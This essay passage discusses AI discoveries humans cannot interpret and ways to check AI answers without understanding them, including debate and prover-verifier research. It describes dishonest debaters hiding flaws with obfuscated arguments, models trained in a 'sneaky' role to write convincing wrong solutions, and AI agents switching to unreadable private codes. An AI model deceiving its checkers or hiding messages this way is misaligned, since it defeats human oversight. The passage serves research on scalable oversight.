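The experiment also shows that people can be taught concepts without anyone putting them into words. The grandmasters picked them up from examples, as chess students usually do. But the filters favoured ideas that a learner could acquire, so the study can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

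### What AlphaFold leaves out

A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 common kinds, and it usually works only when folded into a particular shape. AlphaFold predicts the position of each atom from the order of the amino acids, and estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is.

AlphaFold also uses the sequences of related proteins from other species. Suppose the amino acid at position 12 has a positive charge in some species and a negative one in others, and the amino acid at position 57 always has the opposite charge. The two probably touch in the folded protein, since opposite charges attract and a change in one would favour a matching change in the other. Enough such clues determine most of the shape. Biologists had used them for years before AlphaFold, but less successfully.

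The 2020 competition was a good test because the organisers used proteins whose shapes laboratories had measured but not yet published. AlphaFold's typical error in the position of a protein's backbone was about 0.96 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with about 2.8 for the next best method. AlphaFold has since predicted more than 200 million structures. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* points out that AlphaFold's strength comes from a narrow set of specialised data that scientists took decades to collect.

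Biologists already knew the main forces that fold a protein. Oily amino acids tend to end up inside the protein, away from water, and weak bonds hold neighbouring parts of the chain together. But nobody has a short way to derive a particular protein's shape from these forces. In the terms of Linehan's essay on billion-parameter theories, the theory is AlphaFold's roughly 93 million parameters, which don't resemble an explanation.

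AlphaFold also doesn't show how the chain reaches its shape. If each amino acid in a chain of 100 could take just three positions, the chain would have 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible shapes. Trying them all at ten trillion a second would take more than 10²⁷ years, yet many proteins fold in less than a second. The biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out this puzzle in 1969. The accepted answer is that most small movements towards the final shape lower the chain's energy, so the chain moves towards that shape, like a ball rolling down a funnel, instead of searching at random. This explanation came from physics and experiments, and AlphaFold's predictions add little to it because they show only the final shape.

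In 2022 James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov gave AlphaFold possible structures for a protein without the related sequences it normally uses, and found that its confidence scores could pick out the more accurate ones. This suggests that the network had learned a rough measure of how physically plausible a structure is, and uses the related sequences mainly to find a good starting point. But it has captured only part of the physics. Gwen Buel and Kylie Walters showed the same year that AlphaFold may still predict a protein's normal structure when a single mutation is known to disrupt it, whereas someone who understood why the protein folds would expect the mutation to matter.

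### An enzyme system with no known function

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found an unusual set of genes in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic's researchers had asked for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Scripps News, 950 Claude agents searched for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them to the 20 most promising.

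While reading DNA directly, a Claude agent noticed units of about 200 letters repeated one after another beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme, with a partner gene nearby. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain that an ordinary search would probably have missed this pattern, because such searches sort genes by features a researcher has chosen in advance and ignore other oddities. They also found signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA, which partly explain how it spotted the pattern.

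The enzyme itself was already in the scientific literature. Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the repeats and the additional protein, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen disputes this, saying his group had made essentially the same finding in unpublished work it shared with Claude. According to the same article, Anthropic told reporters that Claude was not trained on users' conversations.

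In the laboratory, Yoon and colleagues found that infected bacteria make large amounts of RNA from the repeats, in separate pieces. They think the pieces may direct the enzyme to different targets. As of early October, nobody knew what the system does.

This is ordinary scientific ignorance, and nothing suggests that the answer is beyond human understanding. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) compares the discovery to CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing, which scientists also first noticed as a strange repeat. Japanese researchers described that repeat in 1987. Biologists did not realise until 2005 that the DNA between the repeats came from viruses, and an experiment confirmed two years later that bacteria use it as a defence. A machine that finds patterns quickly doesn't shorten such experiments much. Gustavo Sudre of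 King's College London told reporters that most of the work comes after noticing an interesting pattern, in turning it into useful knowledge.

### Telling men from women by the retina

Eye doctors have examined the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, since the 1850s, but they never learned to tell a man's retina from a woman's. In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a neural network to do this from photographs. When shown a photograph of a man's retina and one of a woman's, the network gave the man's the higher "male" score 97% of the time.

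The result held up when others tried it. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, scored 93% on the same measure with software that needs no programming. They then tested their network on photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, where many patients have eye disease, and it classified 78.6% correctly. Accuracy was 85.4% when the fovea, the small pit that gives the sharpest vision, was healthy, and 69.4% when it was damaged, so the fovea probably supplies some of the information. The network also correctly classified 77% of the photographs that specialists had rejected as too poor to examine. In one case its answer differed from the recorded sex but matched the patient's genes.

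Researchers first looked for the cue with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affect a network's answer. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2025) explains that a map highlighting the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, does not show whether the network is using the disc's shape, its colour or the blood vessels that cross it.

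Other researchers measured features that people can name. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* reports that women's retinas reflect more green and blue light, their optic discs are more oval, and one of the main arteries runs closer to the fovea. A formula that combined features like these scored 78% in young adults, well above chance but far below Google's network.

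*Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (2023) describes using a network to suggest what to measure. The researchers trained a network, studied its saliency maps, and listed retinal features that might differ between men and women. They shortened the list using 100 new photographs and tested the remaining features on another 400. Separate photographs matter because comparing enough features in one set will produce some differences by chance. Men had more branches in their retinal blood vessels and a greater total vessel length.

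These differences are small. The difference in branches was 0.27 standard deviations, so if the counts follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen man has more branches than a randomly chosen woman only about 58% of the time. Many small differences can add up, though, so there may be no single cue that doctors missed. With k independent cues of this strength, the combined difference is 0.27 × √k standard deviations. About 16 such cues would match the formula's 78%, and about 96 would match Google's 97%.

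If the effects of the cues simply add up, people could study each cue separately and understand the whole fairly well, even if no doctor could weigh 96 cues by eye. This wouldn't work if the effect of each cue depended on the others.

Doctors can learn to recognise some of these features. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues trained 26 ophthalmologists to recognise the features the team had found. Before the training, the doctors did no better than chance or than 31 people with no expertise. Afterwards they did much better.

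The full explanation is still missing. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, published in March 2026, describes the features behind the networks' accuracy as elusive. One reason may be that researchers looked for the cues in a weaker network. The network that led to the finding about blood vessels was trained on 3,306 photographs and scored 73%, while Google's was trained on nearly 1.8 million. The weaker network may never have learned the cues that lift accuracy from 73% to 97%.

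### Circuits that look random

In December 2024 Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University and colleagues in India described a deep-learning system that designs parts of wireless chips. At very high radio frequencies, the shape of the metal on a chip determines how signals pass through it. Engineers usually start from shapes they know, such as coils and straight lines, and adjust the dimensions. The new system treats the space as a grid of tiny squares, each either metal or empty.

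A grid of only 16 by 16 squares has 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, possible layouts, and calculating the electric and magnetic fields for even one is slow. The group therefore trained a neural network to estimate how a layout would behave, and used it to search for layouts with the properties they wanted. The search takes minutes, while an engineer may need days or weeks.

The results look like random blotches. Sengupta said people cannot really understand them, although the designs can work better than conventional ones. He also warned that the system sometimes produces faulty layouts, which engineers have to catch. They can do that without understanding the layout, by running a conventional simulation of the fields and then measuring a finished chip.

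Maxwell's equations, which have described electricity and magnetism since the 1860s, predict what each layout will do. But nobody can give a reason for the layout as a whole, such as "this part filters out the low frequencies". As with the longest wins in chess endgame tables, there may be nothing more to explain. Few people seem to have looked for an explanation, though, since a chip that works is usually all its makers need.

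An older experiment shows the risk of not examining how a design works. In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used simulated evolution to design a circuit that could tell a high tone from a low one. He built it on a chip whose connections a program can rearrange. The finished circuit used fewer than 100 of the chip's cells. Some of them had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit got worse when he disabled them. It also worked less well when he loaded it onto a different part of the same chip. The circuit relied on physical quirks of the particular cells it had evolved on, and Thompson had tested designs only on those cells during the evolution. He and Paul Layzell later worked out much of how the circuit functioned by probing it with laboratory instruments.

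### Whether science will become illegible

Carter accepts that grandmasters have improved by studying engines, but argues in *The Legibility Problem* that chess understates what is coming. Chess engines work within fixed rules, but a scientific AI could change the concepts scientists use to describe the world. Carter draws on the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, who held that major scientific theories replace old concepts with new ones that can't be expressed in the old terms. Germ theory, evolution and quantum mechanics all did this over decades, and AI systems might do it in months.

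Kuhn's examples support the worry about speed better than the worry about understanding. Quantum mechanics may not translate into the physics of 1850, but students learn it without translating it. Carter's other evidence is Moltbook, a social network for AI where users registered more than 2.5 million agents in early 2026. Some agents stopped using English, which could make their messages unreadable. But agents can use a private code to express ordinary ideas, without any new concepts.

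Carter's argument needs alien concepts of the kind that Pierucci and colleagues propose looking for in language models, at least if the gap is to be permanent. In the cases here, the main obstacle was usually something else:

| Case | Main obstacle | What people had learned by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Go and chess ideas | Missing concepts | Top players use some of them in new positions |
| AlphaFold | Many interacting variables | The forces involved, but no short route to a shape |
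| Enzyme system | Length: too much DNA for people to read | The pattern, but not its function |
| Retinal photographs | Many variables, perhaps mostly separate | Several weak cues |
| Radio circuits | Possibly no short description | The physics, but no reason for the layout |

Some of these classifications are uncertain. The retina result would belong with missing concepts if the unexplained accuracy came from a feature that nobody has thought to measure. The radio circuits might turn out to have a design principle. Only the games are clear examples of missing concepts, and people learned at least some of those concepts.

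This is encouraging, though chess and Go are unusually favourable cases. People invented both games, the rules fit on a page, and the learners were among the best players alive. A biologist can't repeat an experiment as easily as a grandmaster can replay a variation.

Metformin, which is Carter's own example, and Sengupta's circuits show that people can use discoveries they cannot interpret, so Carter's further claim that they can't is too strong. To use something, people need to know only what it is for, how to make it and when it will fail. Thompson's circuit met the first two requirements but not the third.

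Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026) are more hopeful than Carter. In *Explainable AI*, they argue that people can learn from opaque models by combining tools that explain a model's output with tests of cause and effect. The retina work roughly followed this approach. Researchers took candidate features from the network and then measured them in new photographs. This produced real knowledge, but it covers only part of what the best networks use.

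The chess study is an early version of the explanatory software that Carter wants, a "translation layer" between human and AI science, and it gives some idea of how much work this kind of explanation takes. AlphaZero taught itself chess in under four hours. Schut and colleagues had to discard nearly all the candidate concepts to find a few worth teaching. Four of the world's best players then studied three or four concepts each and still missed more than half of the new puzzles. With a translation layer for science, someone would have to choose which discoveries deserve that much of an expert's time.

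## How an answer can be checked without being understood

Experts won't have time to learn the idea behind every answer AI produces, but they can often check an answer without understanding it. A proof checker gives near-certainty, but only if someone has stated the question in a formal language and there is a complete proof. Other methods work for more questions but usually give less certainty.

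### Certificates

A certificate is extra information, supplied with an answer, that makes the answer quick to check. Suppose a carrier asks whether some of its 60 parcels together weigh exactly 500 kg. There are 2⁶⁰, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁸, ways to select parcels, and trying them all at a billion a second would take about 37 years. If an AI system answers "yes" and lists the parcels, anyone can add up their weights in a few minutes. The list is a certificate, and it is just as convincing if nobody knows how the AI found it. Each extra parcel doubles the number of possible selections but adds at most one number to the checker's sum.

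The answer "no" is harder to certify. Usually nobody knows a short way to show that all 10¹⁸ selections miss the target. An exception is when every parcel weighs an even number of kilograms and the target is 501, because even numbers can't add up to an odd number.

A certificate can also prove that a number is not prime without giving its factors. If a number p is prime and greater than 2, then 2ᵖ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. So if 91 were prime, 2⁹⁰ would leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 91. But 2¹² is 4,096, or 45 × 91 + 1, so it leaves a remainder of 1, and so does 2⁸⁴, which is (2¹²)⁷. Therefore 2⁹⁰ leaves the same remainder as 2⁶, which is 64. This proves that 91 is not prime without finding its factors, 7 and 13. A computer can do the same for a 600-digit number in a moment, even when no known method could find the factors in a lifetime.

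### Freivalds's test

Allowing a tiny chance of error makes some answers much cheaper to check. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a test for the multiplication of two tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose an AI system says that A × B = C, where

```
A = 1  2     B = 2  0     C =  4   6
    3  4         1  3         10  13
```

The bottom right entry of the product is the bottom row of A times the right column of B, which is 3 × 0 + 4 × 3 = 12, so the 13 in C is wrong. Freivalds's test can catch the mistake without working out the product.

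The checker tosses a coin for each column and writes down a 1 for heads and a 0 for tails. Two heads give the column (1, 1). Multiplying B by this column gives (2, 4), and multiplying A by the result gives (10, 22). Multiplying C by (1, 1) gives (10, 23). The two results would match if C were correct, so C must be wrong.

A head followed by a tail would have missed the mistake, because both calculations then give (4, 10). The test catches this mistake whenever the second toss is a head, which is half the time. It catches a wrong table of any size at least half the time. If a column of C contains a mistake, the possible sequences of tosses can be grouped into pairs that differ only in the toss for that column. Changing that toss from tails to heads adds the true column to one result and the false column to the other. If the results matched before the change, they can't match after it, so at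 least one sequence in each pair reveals the mistake.

A wrong table therefore passes one trial with a probability of at most ½, and passes 20 independent trials with a probability of at most

(½)²⁰ = 1/1,048,576,

which is below one in a million. A correct table always passes. For tables with 10,000 rows and columns, the usual method of multiplication takes 10¹² steps, while 20 trials take about 6 × 10⁹, or some 170 times fewer.

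The AI must commit to C before the checker tosses the coins. If it knew the tosses in advance, it could supply a wrong table whose errors the check would miss.

### Questioning a stronger prover

Some answers have no known short certificate. If the carrier asked exactly how many selections of parcels weigh 500 kg, a full list might run to trillions of lines. In the mid-1980s Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff proposed that a checker could instead ask random questions of the prover, whoever supplied the answer. According to MIT's lecture notes *SumCheck* (2026), such an interactive proof must let an honest prover convince the checker of a true claim at least two-thirds of the time, while no prover, however powerful, may convince the checker of a false one more than a third of the time. Repeating the conversation and accepting the majority result makes both kinds of error as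 rare as one likes.

The sum-check protocol, for example, can check a count without anyone going through the things counted. Take the condition "A is true or B is true". Let x be 1 if A is true and 0 if not, and define y the same way for B. The formula x + y − xy equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it doesn't, so its values for the four combinations of x and y add up to the number of combinations that meet the condition, which is 3. Suppose a dishonest prover claims that the total is 4.

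1. The checker asks for the sum over y = 0 and y = 1, with x left as a variable. The true answer is x + 1, but its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to only 3. To defend the lie, the prover sends 2x + 1, whose values add up to 4.
2. The checker picks a random whole number between 0 and 999,999 for x, say 10. The prover's formula gives 21, so the prover must now defend 21 as the sum of 10 − 9y over y = 0 and y = 1. The true sum is 11.
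3. The prover has to lie again, and sends 10 + y in place of 10 − 9y, because 10 + 11 = 21.
4. The checker picks a random number for y, say 5. The prover's formula gives 15. The checker puts x = 10 and y = 5 into the original formula, gets −35, and rejects the claim.

The prover's false claim goes undetected only if, in some round, the false formula and the true one give the same value at the random number chosen. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the chance of this is at most one in a million in each round. More generally, with m variables, formulas of degree at most d, and N numbers to choose from, a false claim survives with a probability of at most md/N. With 60 variables, the conversation would last only 60 rounds even though the sum would have 2⁶⁰ terms.

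The computer scientist Adi Shamir extended this idea to a huge range of problems with his theorem IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems for which a fast checker can verify the answer through an interactive proof. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. PSPACE includes working out who wins a game of Go with a limit on the number of turns. *Lecture Notes 22* dates the theorem to 26 December 1989, 13 days after four other researchers had found interactive proofs for counting problems. Interactive proofs can't reach beyond PSPACE, because a computer with that much memory could explore every possible conversation and calculate the best prover's chance of success.

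So a checker can verify answers that it could not have found in the lifetime of the universe. But the theorem applies only to questions that both sides have stated exactly. At the last step above, the checker caught the lie by putting two numbers into the original formula, but there is no such formula for whether a drug is safe. The prover may also need an impractical amount of time. MIT describes a later protocol that keeps an honest prover's work manageable for calculations that split into many parallel parts.

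The theory also assumes that the checker never makes mistakes. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, drop this assumption and ask when a fallible person can rely on such checks. In one of their examples, a conference organiser checks an AI's schedule against requirements picked at random. Suppose there are 200 requirements and the schedule breaks 20 of them. 29 random checks will find a problem about 95% of the time. If the schedule breaks only one, they will find it just 14% of the time. More checks help, but each gives the organiser another chance to reject a correct schedule by mistake. If the chance of that mistake is 1% per check, the organiser would reject a correct schedule about one time in four over 29 checks.

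Freivalds's test and the sum-check protocol are powerful because they turn a single mistake, wherever it is, into a disagreement that at least half of the possible random choices will expose. We know of no equivalent method for most human arguments, so somebody has to find the flaw itself.

### Following one disputed step

A second AI system could look for the flaw. The theory gives some reason to expect this to work, because random questioning of one prover has the same power as a game between two clever players (Barrington and Maciel, *IP = PSPACE*, 2000). Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed such a game, played through ordinary argument, in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information.

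The judge doesn't need to follow the whole argument. Suppose Alice, one of the debaters, says there are 78,499 primes up to a million, one too many. Her opponent, Bob, makes her give separate counts for the primes up to 500,000 and those above it. The true counts are 41,538 and 36,960, so Alice must overstate at least one of them. Bob says which one, and she has to split that range in half again. After 20 rounds a single number is left, which Alice says is prime and Bob says is not. The judge only has to check whether that number is prime.

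Irving and colleagues showed that if both debaters play perfectly, a fast and reliable judge can settle any question in PSPACE this way. They call this an analogy, because real debaters will not play perfectly and a human judge is not an algorithm. Whether debate works in practice depends on their central assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In a first experiment, the judge was a simple program that had to identify a handwritten digit from a few pixels. When two debaters chose the pixels to reveal, its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

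The 2018 scheme also assumed that an honest debater could carry out an exponential number of steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed this assumption. Its honest debater has to do only a manageable amount of work, even against an opponent with far more computing power. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge, which loses much of the advantage of having to follow only one step.

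Even a debater who knows that an argument is wrong may be unable to say where. Suppose Alice claims that a certain 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the smaller numbers into ranges and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob can use the remainder test that worked for 91 to show that she is wrong. But the rules require him to point to a range that contains a factor, and nobody knows how to find one in a reasonable time. If he guesses wrong, he loses. Researchers call an argument like Alice's an obfuscated argument, and such arguments have arisen in experiments without anyone planning them.

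*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice still breaks her claim into parts, but Bob only estimates the probability that each part is true. Alice must then choose a part and say whether his estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen part, and a person judges the last, smallest part.

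If Alice has divided her false claim into four ranges and neither she nor Bob knows where the factor is, Bob gives each range a 25% chance of containing it. The range Alice picks probably doesn't contain it, so Bob's estimate is off by only ¼. If the same thing happens in the next round, his error falls to about 1/16. Alice's reward is proportional to Bob's errors, so she gains almost nothing by hiding the flaw.

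However, the new rules can also defeat a correct argument. Bob can cast a little doubt on every part, so an honest Alice can be sure of winning only if small doubts about the parts add up to a small doubt about the whole. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies support. Critics would have to overturn a quarter of the favourable studies before the majority disappeared, so this argument is fairly stable. By contrast, if a proof has 100 steps that all have to be right, a 1% doubt about each could add up to complete doubt about the conclusion. The protocol may reject such a proof even if it is valid. This is the safer mistake, but it makes the method better suited to weighing evidence than to checking long chains of reasoning.

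The main theorem of their first version contained an error in the definition of stability. Three team members found the error, and a July 2026 revision corrects it.

### Experiments with weaker judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes the best recent test with human judges. The 507 participants judged claims about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each participant chose between a true and a false statement. Some then chose again after reading a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each made three short arguments. Others questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others.

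Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. The single adviser made no significant difference, with accuracy going from 51.3% to 48.8%. Weaker AI systems also judged the debates, with mixed results:

| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
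| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

The people improved, but more than two in five of them were still wrong after the debate, compared with the half expected from random guessing. Confidence gave some indication of who was right. Among the human judges who were at least 85% confident after a debate, 75% were correct, but nearly three-quarters of the judgments fell below that level of confidence. Combining several people's votes and giving more weight to the confident ones raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

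Letting AI judges discuss a case among themselves could make their verdicts worse. In panels made up of copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up their view more often when it was correct than when it was false. This is evidence against the assumption that lies are easier to refute than to tell, although panels of different models showed the opposite pattern.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reported more encouraging results from an earlier experiment. Human judges reached 70.1% accuracy after a debate, and AI judges instructed to play particular kinds of people reached up to 78.5%. All five types of judge did better with a debate than with a single adviser.

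*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found a likely reason for such differences. The study used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles whose answers a computer can check. A stronger model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. Adding the critic improved the judging by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of the five pairings of models, compared with hearing only from the proposer, and made no difference in the other two.

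The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge tested its objections rather than just summarising them. For example, if a critic gives an input on which a program fails, the judge can trace the program through that input and see the failure. Further rounds of argument added nothing measurable, so most of the benefit came from a single good objection. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairings.

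Weak judges may also do better when the AI systems cooperate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers worked through their disagreement step by step instead of each trying to win. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judges' performance by 6.3% on average but slightly hurt that of the stronger ones. A judge who relies on the advisers' agreement has less protection if both make the same mistake.

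None of these experiments tests debate on an answer that people can't understand. The researchers needed to know the right answers to score the judges, so they chose questions that experts or computers could already settle.

### Training AI to write checkable answers

Researchers can also train the AI to give answers that are easier to check. Training it only to be correct can have the opposite effect. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) rewarded a model only for getting grade-school maths problems right. The model got better at the problems, but its written solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible. People with 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

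They then trained two models against each other. The larger one, the prover, wrote solutions in one of two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earned a reward for correct solutions that convinced the smaller model, the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earned a reward for wrong solutions that convinced the verifier. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, and the process was repeated with the new solutions added to the verifier's training data.

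Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful solutions became more accurate. People also judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately, even though the training had used only the small model's judgments. By the end, the solutions were as easy to check as those from before the training, and far more of them were right. But the model still solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correct answers, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". Letting the model reason in any form and then write a separate explanation for the checker might avoid this loss.

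The mistakes in the sneaky solutions also became subtler. For example, a solution might turn a single phrase of the problem into the wrong equation. People caught fewer of these mistakes, although that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. A clear, convincing solution can therefore be wrong, and the same training can teach a model to write both correct and incorrect ones.

The training worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power, but became unstable at a ten-thousandth. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the verifier can be too weak, though they could not rule out poor settings as the cause. If they are right, the method might fail when an AI is far enough ahead of the people checking it. The method also relied on problems with known answers, so its success on school maths is weak evidence that it would work on problems nobody has solved.

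### Testing answers against the world

The only way to check many scientific and medical answers is to see whether they work. Researchers commonly test a prediction system on held-out data, which are cases that weren't used to train it. In a controlled trial, they assign patients at random to a treatment or a comparison group. Other differences between the groups then tend to even out, so the trial can show that a treatment works even if nobody knows why.

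Such tests easily miss rare failures. A system that makes no mistakes in 1,000 randomly chosen cases could still have an error rate of about 3 in 1,000, because a system with that rate would make no mistakes in 1,000 cases about 5% of the time. By the same reasoning, ruling out a fatal error that happens once in 100,000 cases takes about 300,000 cases.

Some failures also appear too late. For about three decades, doctors gave many pregnant women a synthetic hormone called DES to prevent miscarriages. A controlled trial of about 1,650 women, published in 1953, found that it didn't work. In 1971 doctors in Boston linked DES to a rare cancer in the daughters of women who had taken it. The cancer affects roughly one in 1,000 of these daughters, usually in their teens or early twenties. The women who took DES in the trial would have had about 420 daughters, so the trial would probably not have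 revealed the danger even if it had lasted 20 years.

A system can also report how confident it is in each answer. Its confidence is well calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. This helps people decide which answers to check first, but confidence can be well calibrated on average and still be far too high for some kinds of cases. Suppose a system gives 1,000 diagnoses with 90% confidence, and gets 855 of 900 routine cases right but only 45 of 100 unusual ones. Its confidence looks perfectly calibrated because 900 of the 1,000 diagnoses are right, even though it is twice as high as it should be for the unusual cases.

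Calibration also holds only for cases like those in the test. A new disease or an unfamiliar kind of patient can make the error rate measured in the test useless. Among Moorfields' patients, a network that identified sex from healthy retinas did much worse on diseased ones. Zhang and colleagues contrast calibration with a random check like the organiser's, which has a known chance of exposing a false claim whatever the AI does.

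### When the experts' answer is wrong

Held-out tests rely on somebody knowing the right answers, and experts make mistakes. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A leading expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less. Each has an answer, usually a number, that is easy to check but hard to guess. One problem is to calculate how fast hypothetical particles called axions would turn into light inside a solid, for two given masses.

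OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web access and the ability to run programs, solved 49 of the 50 for under three dollars each on average. Its score looked lower at first because several more of its answers didn't match the experts' solutions. The experts then found subtle errors in those solutions, and correcting them showed that Astra's answers were all right.

The one problem it failed was to find an equation that would produce a given curve, and none of the five AI systems in the study solved it. Chandra and colleagues admit that the intended solution relies on a loose reading of the question. They also found two other problems that left some conventions unspecified, and adjusted the marking accordingly.

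A marker who trusted the original solutions would have counted correct answers as mistakes. Using those solutions to train a model would have rewarded it for repeating the experts' errors. Rechecking only the answers that differ from the experts' would create a different bias, because a model that made the same mistake as an expert would still get credit.

The experts could settle these disagreements because they understood the calculations well enough to find their own mistakes. They might not have managed this if Astra had used a method they couldn't follow. In that case, they could have asked other systems to solve the problem independently, or tested the answer in simple cases where they already knew the result. Agreement would have been good evidence, though systems trained on the same papers can make the same mistake.

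### Questions without a check

Chandra and colleagues point out that in physics, someone has to build a theory, decide what is worth asking about it, and turn the question into a calculation before there is an answer to check. In their experience, AI systems asked to suggest new problems dwell on details that physicists find uninteresting. The systems' suggestions may improve, but there is no certificate that shows a question is worth asking.

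Questions about values raise a similar difficulty. Zhang and colleagues exclude statements that are neither definitely true nor definitely false, which probably rules out "this is a fair way to share out scarce organs". Two AI systems could still debate that statement in front of a person, and might raise considerations the person had missed. But nobody could score the person's verdict as Carro and colleagues scored their judges, because there is no agreed answer to compare it with.

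Other answers can be fully checked only when it is too late to use them. An AI system might predict that releasing a new organism will not damage any ecosystem over the next 200 years. Researchers can test parts of this prediction in a laboratory, but they cannot run a controlled trial of the whole prediction because there is only one Earth. They will know the outcome only long after they have had to decide whether to release the organism.

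All these methods require people to state what they are checking, and xenocomplexity could make that impossible. The organiser knows what a conflict in the schedule is, and Riemann stated his hypothesis long before Alpöge and Claude proved it. If an AI system made a discovery that it could express only in concepts people lacked, people could still test any resulting predictions that were in familiar terms, such as whether a patient recovers. But they could not check the discovery itself, because they would not understand the claim.

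## When it is reasonable to act on an answer nobody understands

People often have to decide before they can fully check an answer, and waiting has drawbacks too. Philosophers disagree about how much the decision should depend on having an explanation.

A treatment for ageing is a good test of their arguments. Suppose an AI system designs a single injection for healthy 40-year-olds that makes a thousand changes to their cells. Treated mice live a third longer. In a five-year trial with 3,000 people, the treated group kept stronger muscles and healthier arteries than the comparison group and fell ill no more often. Nobody can explain why the thousand changes work together. The AI predicts that patients will live about ten years longer and come to no harm. If it is wrong about the harm, they will die of a brain disease about 25 years after the injection, too late for a five-year trial to have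 detected it.

### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that doctors have often used treatments without knowing how they work. They prescribed aspirin for more than 70 years before anyone knew how it relieved pain. They have used lithium to steady patients' moods for over half a century and still aren't sure how it works. London traces the point to Aristotle, who observed that people with experience but no theory often get better results than people who know only the theory.

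Explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long treated breast cancer with drastic operations because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop the cancer from returning. Trials eventually showed that they were wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which many had expected to protect them. More of them developed cancer than in the comparison group, and the researchers stopped the trial early.

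London concludes that a careful test deserves more trust than a plausible theory. A less accurate diagnostic system leads to more deaths, so London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless it brings some compensating benefit.

*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* replies that doctors may prefer a system they can interpret to a more accurate one they can't, and an accurate system is of little use if doctors ignore it. Suppose doctors working alone get 80% of diagnoses right, an opaque system gets 95% and an interpretable one gets 90%. If doctors follow the opaque system half the time and the interpretable one nine times out of ten, they will get 87.5% right with the opaque system and 89% with the interpretable one. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* adds that even an explanation that only approximates what the system did can make doctors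 more accurate when they work with it. Blackman's 2025 review of the arguments finds a compelling case against letting opaque systems act on their own, but not against opaque medical AI in general.

London's argument supports the injection less than it seems to. London wants regulators to limit each system to tasks where tests have shown it to be accurate. The trial tested the injection's effects over five years, but nobody has tested the prediction about the next 20. Older unexplained drugs also have a long history. Carter points out that metformin came out of herbal medicine, chemical purification, animal studies and clinical trials, and that AI-made discoveries may not follow this path.

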